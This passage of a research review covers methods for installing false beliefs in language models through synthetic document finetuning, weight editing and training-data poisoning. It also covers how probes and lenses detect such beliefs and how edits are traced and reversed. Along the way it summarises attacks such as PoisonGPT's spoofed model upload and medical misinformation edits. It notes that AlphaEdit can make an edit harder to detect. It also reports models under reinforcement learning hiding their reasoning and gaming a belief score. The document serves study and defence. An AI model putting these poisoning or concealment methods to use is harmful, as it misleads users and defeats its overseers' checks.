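Related beliefs changed even when the model had been confident in them before the edit. Statements that started near 0 tended to rise most, and those that started near 1 tended to fall most. The rank correlation between starting score and change was −0.67 for related statements and −0.39 for their negations. Some of this could be an artefact, because a score near 0 has little room to fall and an extreme first reading is likely to be followed by a milder one. But unrelated statements showed no such trend, so an artefact probably doesn't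 explain all of it.

This does not necessarily conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that plausible claims are easier to install, because a belief can strengthen a lot and still end up weak. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score for the cake advice rose by 0.38 but finished at 0.47, lower than the score for either of the other claims.

SDF also brought the scores of ordinary true and false statements closer together. In the larger model, the gap fell from 0.88 before training to between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards, mostly because true statements scored lower. Refitting the probe didn't restore the gap. Training on neutral or truthful conversations left it unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so false content isn't the only possible cause.

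The readings also don't behave like probabilities. The readings for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but for the dwarf planet in the smaller model they added up to 1.20 before training and 1.25 after. This kind of coherence is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief-like representation.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Unlike a truth probe, it does not need labelled examples.

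Changing an activation slightly in a middle layer changes the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The lens averages it over many positions and about a thousand prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t.

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t. Multiplying an activation by J(l) converts it to the final layer's representation, and the model's output matrix then ranks the vocabulary. Averaging over prompts is meant to remove effects specific to one context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

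In November 2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used the lens to look for signs of disbelief in Qwen3-8B. The researchers put each claim in the marked prompt field that prompt-conditioned SDF relies on. They then counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens came from a list of 50 English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count at the end of the field, just after the model has read the claim.

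| Model | Claim in the field | Falsity-related words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False claims installed in other models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, not seen in training | 0.013 |

The second row shows that the measure can detect a false claim. The next two show that ordinary SDF removes the signal mainly for the claim it installed. Prompt-conditioned SDF removes it for claims the model has never seen. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the signal did not disappear merely because training had made the original lens unreliable.

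The researchers take this as a sign that the model isn't treating the claim as false, but it might not be judging the claim at all. When they put well-known false statements in the system prompt without the field, the trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 falsity-related words, compared with 1.74 for the original model. Inside the field, the trained models' count fell to almost zero, which may mean only that they have learned not to examine the field's contents. The word list could also miss some forms of disbelief. A model that rejected the claim that New York is the capital of Canada might represent "Ottawa" internally, which isn't on the list.

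The lens readings predict behaviour only loosely. The original model maintained a false claim through two rounds of push-back in 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent after prompt-conditioned SDF. But within the prompt-conditioned model, the readings did not predict which claims it would maintain (rank correlation +0.03). After reinforcement learning, they predicted this moderately (−0.37). More than half of the conversations with the prompt-conditioned model ended without it maintaining the claim, even though its activations had shown little sign of disbelief.

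### Truth, familiarity or likely assertion

Most of the statements used to train truth probes are true in the ordinary sense, but they are also familiar, widely repeated and what people would expect a chat model to say. A probe could be detecting any of these properties. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), the notion of truth that models encode is consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. This would fit the results for SDF, since 40,000 documents could plausibly outweigh what a model has read about one vote in Kansas but not what it has read about gravity.

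Familiarity alone is an unlikely explanation. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), models generally gave true and false statements the highest probabilities, fictional statements lower ones, and statements about invented things the lowest, so true and false statements can be similarly familiar. *Social Priors* (2026) finetuned versions of Qwen3-32B on text about different worlds, then used a probe fitted to the original model to score claims about each world and their negations. Negating a claim keeps nearly all its words, so a probe that detected familiar words should give both versions similar scores. Instead, in all 12 cases that could be tested, negation lowered the scores of claims from the world a model was finetuned on and raised the scores of claims from the other worlds.

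The negation check doesn't rule out that the probe is tracking what the model is likely to assert, because a model trained on a claim is also less likely to assert its negation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), shows how easily a probe can do this. They fitted a "factuality" probe to Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was opposite day and it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the probe's readings reversed, and it rated false answers to basic science questions as factual. The probe had apparently learned to detect which answer was appropriate in the conversation.

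They then added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training to make it more robust. Its readings on general science now stayed roughly stable, but its readings on the topic of a conversation could still reverse. For example, after a conversation in which a model claimed to be conscious, the probe read the answer that the model had experiences as factual. Replaying a script that Gemma hadn't written was enough to cause a reversal, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. A reversal after prompting may therefore reflect the role that the prompt sets up. SDF claims read as true without any such prompt, so role-play is a less obvious explanation for them, though still a possible one.

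Some roles barely change the probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and tested claims those people would have believed, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that an invisible ether carries light. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14.2 per cent of the time when challenged. Prompting also changed the scores little.

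The results probably differ from those of Slocum and colleagues because of the prompts. Slocum and colleagues argued in their prompts that a particular claim was true, while a prompt to play Darwin gives a model no evidence for the ether. The two groups also placed the statements differently in the conversation, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they used Slocum and colleagues' placement.

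In the same study, a more thorough method of character training made the model defend the old beliefs 62.3 per cent of the time, but raised the probe score by only 0.12. Another model had emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training had made it behave badly in general. Its probe scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, but it defended false claims slightly less often, 56 per cent of the time. The two defence rates come from different sets of claims, but they suggest that probes and debates measure different things.

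### One belief or a set of dispositions

*Not One Belief* (2026) describes research in which models' confidence did not change together with their answers and activations, though it should if a model had a single belief about, for example, the temperature for baking cakes. A model's stated confidence predicted whether it would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while its token probabilities tracked correctness. In another study, the internal direction for stated confidence was nearly at right angles to the one for accuracy. The paper also cautions that a probe can learn its task from the labels instead of revealing what a model encodes.

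*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition of belief, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently produces that claim, or something similar, when asked directly. The paper accepts that this consistency may not extend to other contexts. By this standard, the model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity might count as believing the law, even though it rejects it when asked to find an error.

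Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model, because its behaviour gives limited evidence and its activations are fully accessible. But they require that the model use the representation to produce its output, which a probe alone can't show. Researchers have made models' answers more truthful by changing activations along a truth direction, which is evidence that models use such representations in general. The probe tests on installed claims only read the activations. A stronger test would shift the activation for the cake claim back across the boundary and see whether the model's recipes return to 350°F.

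*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that there may be no definite answer to what current models believe. It gives examples of prompts that seem to change a model's beliefs, so a model might contradict what it said elsewhere and still be honest. If so, asking which prompts produce which answers is more useful than asking whether the model "really" believes the cake claim, and the most informative probe is one that predicts those answers.

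### Training against a measure of belief

A measure of belief is most useful when nobody has optimised the model to do well on it. In an independent test, a model told to pretend that a false claim was true scored 100 per cent on all four behavioural measures that Wang and colleagues introduced with SDF, higher than SDF itself. This result is better read as a false positive than as a successful installation. The risk of such errors grows when researchers use these scores to choose between training methods, because they may select for convincing pretence.

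Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by rewarding the score directly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* did this by penalising mentions of the prompt. In one early run, the belief rate reached 100 per cent because the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, where doubts or references to the prompt would have appeared. In another early version, closer inspection showed that 17 per cent of the rewarded responses did not express genuine belief. The researchers changed the training to prevent these failures, but the model may still have learned only to hide its source.

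The model was not trained against the Jacobian lens, so for that model the lens's readings are better evidence than the belief rate. The readings would lose this advantage if someone rewarded a model for keeping falsity-related words out of its activations, because the model could learn to represent disbelief in a form the lens doesn't detect. The same applies to truth probes.

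## Uses, misuse and detection of installed false beliefs

Researchers mostly install false beliefs because they want a model whose beliefs they know. To test a lie detector, for example, they need cases in which a model asserts something it doesn't believe, and these are hard to identify without knowing what it believes. If SDF has taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, they can ask it to deny this and see whether the detector reacts. The test only works if the model believes the claim. If it merely repeats the claim, a detector that flags the repetition as a lie may be right.

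Researchers can also install false beliefs to see how a model behaves when it believes it is in a situation that isn't real. In some safety experiments, they trained a model on documents about how its developer supposedly trains it, then checked whether its behaviour changed. Researchers have also suggested giving false beliefs to models they don't trust, as a precaution in case those models try to cause harm.

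### Replacing hazardous knowledge with errors

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on training it to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of their models by filtering the relevant documents out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They tested the models on four-option questions about related biology, excluding those that other models could guess from the options alone. Filtering lowered accuracy from 43 to about 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

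The researchers expected false information to strengthen this protection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote a collection of biology papers in two ways. One version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced most of the content with scrambled school-level cell biology. The researchers then added these documents to the last stage of pretraining.

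The false documents gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone. They seemed to slightly slow the models' learning when someone later trained them on the real papers, but only according to the multiple-choice test. On other tests, the false documents raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. A simple guessing strategy, always choosing the longest answer, gets 46 per cent of the benchmark's full set of questions right.

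They also suspect that the documents failed to install any coherent belief, because Claude rewrote each paper separately. Two papers about the same organism could contradict each other, and the scrambled version was partly nonsense by design. SDF documents avoid this by sharing one universe context. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using scattered errors than against using a consistent false account. Even a well-installed error might offer limited protection, because the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the right information.

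### Edited models passed off as genuine

People can also use these methods to make a model mislead its users. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name of its real developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page included warnings that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but no warning that the model would give false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after the pair admitted what they had done.

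Huynh and Hardouin argue that ordinary benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, because the original and edited models differed by only 0.1 per cent in accuracy on ToxiGen. But ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so nobody would expect it to reveal a false claim about the moon. Their company was also developing a tool to certify where models come from. The demonstration still shows that an edited model can look genuine to someone who downloads it, though they didn't test whether the edit would survive further training.

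*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) tested edits with 1,025 false biomedical statements. Each edit changed one feed-forward layer, or about 1.1 per cent of the model's weights. The edits made the false completions much more probable, including in paraphrased prompts, but did not change how well the model predicted ordinary text. In several contexts, an edited GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

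They also edited Llama 3 8B with false statements related to questions from the United States medical licensing examination. The edits changed the model's answer 36.0 per cent of the time, but not necessarily to the one an attacker would want.

Han and colleagues conclude that the false statements become part of the model's internal knowledge. Their main evidence is that paraphrases and longer passages agree with the edit, but localised edits often achieve this and still fail on reverse questions and true-or-false judgements. They also report that the false statements persist over time, but they tested this by asking the model unrelated questions in the middle of a conversation and then returning to the false claim. A conversation doesn't change the weights, so this test provides little evidence about whether an edit would survive further training.

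### False claims planted in training data

An attacker who can't alter a model directly might still alter its training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was planted text. In one experiment, this text favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. The models then went through the usual chat training, first on example conversations and then on preferences between answers.

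The planted preferences still had a measurable effect afterwards. For example, when asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller. This is better evidence of persistence than the edited medical models provide, because the later training changed the weights, but none of that training was aimed at correcting the false claims. The attack was also large, using 100 million tokens (0.1 per cent of the data), five times as many as SDF normally uses for one universe context. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that the planted text was in an easily identifiable chat format, so a developer might be able to filter it out.

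Zhang and colleagues measured only how models answered new wordings of the planted comparisons. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a planted fact also affects decisions. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and had them play a guessing game with a board of eight cities. A fixed program asks the model seven questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four of the cities, and then picks the city that best fits the answers. If a model consistently treated Berlin as the capital of France, the program would pick Berlin.

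The table shows results, in per cent, for four of the models after training on 1,000 statements per country. The comparison models trained on the same text with the true capitals.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False capital picked, true training | False capital picked, false training | True capital picked, true training | True capital picked, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
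| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

Every model strongly preferred the false capital in direct tests but seldom led the program to it. Part of this gap arises because the game lets the program correct any single wrong answer. But the gap also appears before any correction. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side on only 42.4 per cent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after truthful training. The training text consisted of short statements rather than varied documents, which may be why so little carried over to the game.

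False statements can affect a model's decisions even when it answers direct questions correctly. With half as many false statements, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the program switched from the true capital to the false one. Further training on the truth restored the direct answers but not the decisions, so a developer who checked only the direct answers could wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

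Tian and Rizoiu found a similar effect with a real piece of misinformation. Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. A Qwen3.5 model trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson. The number varied widely between training runs (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers). The models kept describing arson arrests even after they had lost the inflated figure.

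These are all experiments. In a real case from November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers. Those answers resulted from the choice of online sources, not from false documents in Alexa's training data.

### Finding a localised edit

A classifier may be able to tell whether someone has edited a particular fact in a model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained one on models' internal activations and output probabilities. The classifier needed little training data and also worked on facts from domains it wasn't trained on. But an investigator needs to have some idea of which fact to test, because they can't check every fact a model might contain.

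Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, look for the edit in the weights instead. A ROME update has rank one, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80 per cent of the multipliers have the same sign, so the edit pushes most rows of the matrix in one direction. The rows become unusually similar, which makes the edited layer easy to spot. In Llama 3, about half the rows move each way, and their similarity hardly changes.

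To recover the new object, the researchers insert an edited matrix into the model and give it a fixed, meaningless input. They then train one layer, leaving that matrix unchanged, until the model outputs the edit's new object. After training on 600 edits, the model can name the object of an edit it has never seen. The method doesn't require the original matrix or the prompt used for the edit, but the investigator has to know which layer to examine and have many example edits for the same model.

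Undoing the edit relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to appear among the largest parts. In GPT-2 XL, the first part is almost the same as the ROME update (cosine similarity 0.98). Removing the first few parts therefore removes most of the edit, and the smaller parts often still produce the old answer. The table gives the results for ROME in per cent, with the number of removed parts that worked best for each model.

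| Model | New object identified from the weights | Original answer recovered | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

The recovery figures somewhat overstate how often reversing an edit restores the model's original output, because they compare only the next token. GPT-J continued the prompt "Malha, in" with "the state of São" before the edit and with "the north of the country" after the reversal. This counts as a recovery because both continuations begin with "the".

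Other editing methods leave a weaker trace. In Qwen2.5, the detection method identified the object of a MEMIT edit about as often as with ROME, but recovered the original answer at most 54.9 per cent of the time. It identified fewer than 3 per cent of the objects inserted by AlphaEdit. Undoing AlphaEdit's changes to Llama 3 required removing 2,162 parts of each edited matrix, more than half of the total, and recovered only 64 per cent of the original answers. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes the edit less prominent. An attacker could therefore use AlphaEdit to make an edit harder to detect and undo.

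### Editing the old fact back in

Someone who has kept the original weights can undo an edit by restoring them. Someone who knows which fact changed can also make a second edit in the opposite direction. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested this second approach on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with CounterFact. The second edit made the original object once again more probable than the false one in at least 98.9 per cent of cases, whether they used ROME, MEMIT or single-layer finetuning.

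The rest of the model's behaviour didn't fully return to its original state. The clearest sign is that locality ended up higher than in the unedited model. Meng and colleagues measured locality of 83.0 per cent in unedited GPT-J. It fell to 10.2 per cent after finetuning made the false edit, then rose to 99.3 per cent after finetuning reversed it. CounterFact's neighbouring subjects share the edited subject's original object, so after an edit that restores French as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, a model that answers "French" for everyone gets a nearly perfect score. The second edit probably changed answers about neighbouring subjects as the first had, but this time towards the correct answers. The model also predicted ordinary text slightly worse after the second edit than after the first.

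ROME broke the model in 4 of 1,000 cases, and the same four facts caused the collapse in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The second edit didn't repair the damage, and in two of the cases it made it worse. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that the relations caused the collapses, since all four facts concern twin cities or locations. Another possible cause is the mismatch between keys in ROME's original code, because all four subjects are single words at the start of the prompt, such as "Chicago" and "Moscow", where no earlier text affects the key.

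### Finding beliefs trained from documents

These detection methods don't transfer easily to SDF. Youssef and colleagues tested edits to between one and six matrices, while SDF usually makes small changes throughout the model. Those changes are often low-rank too, so they might be detectable, but the poor results with AlphaEdit suggest that low rank alone doesn't make a change detectable if it doesn't stand out. The nearest equivalent for SDF is the probe that Slocum and colleagues trained on other installed claims, which identified most of the false ones but missed those about recent events. Like the classifier for edited facts, it can only check a claim that somebody already suspects.

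A stricter test would use the model itself as the detector. Researchers could install 100 false facts, train the model to distinguish 50 of them from true ones, and test whether it could also distinguish the other 50. If it failed, it would be much harder to argue that the model was only pretending to believe the false facts.

To undo SDF without the original weights, a developer could train the model on documents that state the truth. Tian and Rizoiu's results are a reason for caution, although the false beliefs in their experiments came from short statements.

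### Lying to a model during training

A developer can influence a model's beliefs more through training than through any conversation. A developer who has used training to install false beliefs may later need the model to believe something true, such as a promise to keep an agreement or an assurance that it is not being tested. A model that knew about SDF would have reason to doubt both. Restricting SDF to research models only partly solves this, because experiments are most useful when they resemble real use. A model in public use may therefore suspect that it is in an experiment and be distrustful too.

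One reply is that training data already contain propaganda, spam and honest mistakes. *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites studies in which models repeated familiar false claims about vaccines and cancer treatments and added scientific-sounding explanations. No model can safely treat all its training text as true, so a few more false documents may change little about how much it should trust that text. They could still affect how much it should trust the developer, who wrote the synthetic documents but not the propaganda.

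Developers could also tell the model that its training data include false documents about one dangerous topic and no others. A virology professor might similarly tell students that the course contains some deliberate errors, to hinder anyone who wants to misuse it, and the students would have little reason to distrust the professor about other subjects. However, the model would have to take the developer's word that the false documents cover only one topic.

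*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that training on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems could lead a capable model to resent its developers. Developers add these documents in the hope that the model will imitate the systems described. Nothing else in the training data refers to the documents, so a model that is good at inferring where a text came from could recognise them as fabricated. It might then identify with familiar stories in which children discover that their parents have lied to them about the world. The post describes this argument as speculative.

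Commenters on the post point out that there is no empirical evidence for such resentment, and that Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent reliability of a source made little difference to SDF. A model would also need to recognise the documents during training, or remember them in detail later. Even then, it might not single them out, because developers use synthetic text for many other purposes. The post's author answers that this kind of training can use 11 billion synthetic tokens, compared with about 20 million in the SDF experiments, and that models already represent the least plausible installed claims differently from real knowledge. Evidence from current models suggests the opposite, since SDF made Qwen3-14B more inclined to treat invented things as real, but this is weak evidence about models that can reason about their own training.

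Experimenters can currently tell a model that it has been finetuned on something false with little effect on their experiments, because doing so barely weakens most beliefs installed by SDF. This also means that disclosure does little for the model, which is told that some of its beliefs are false but usually can't identify which ones.
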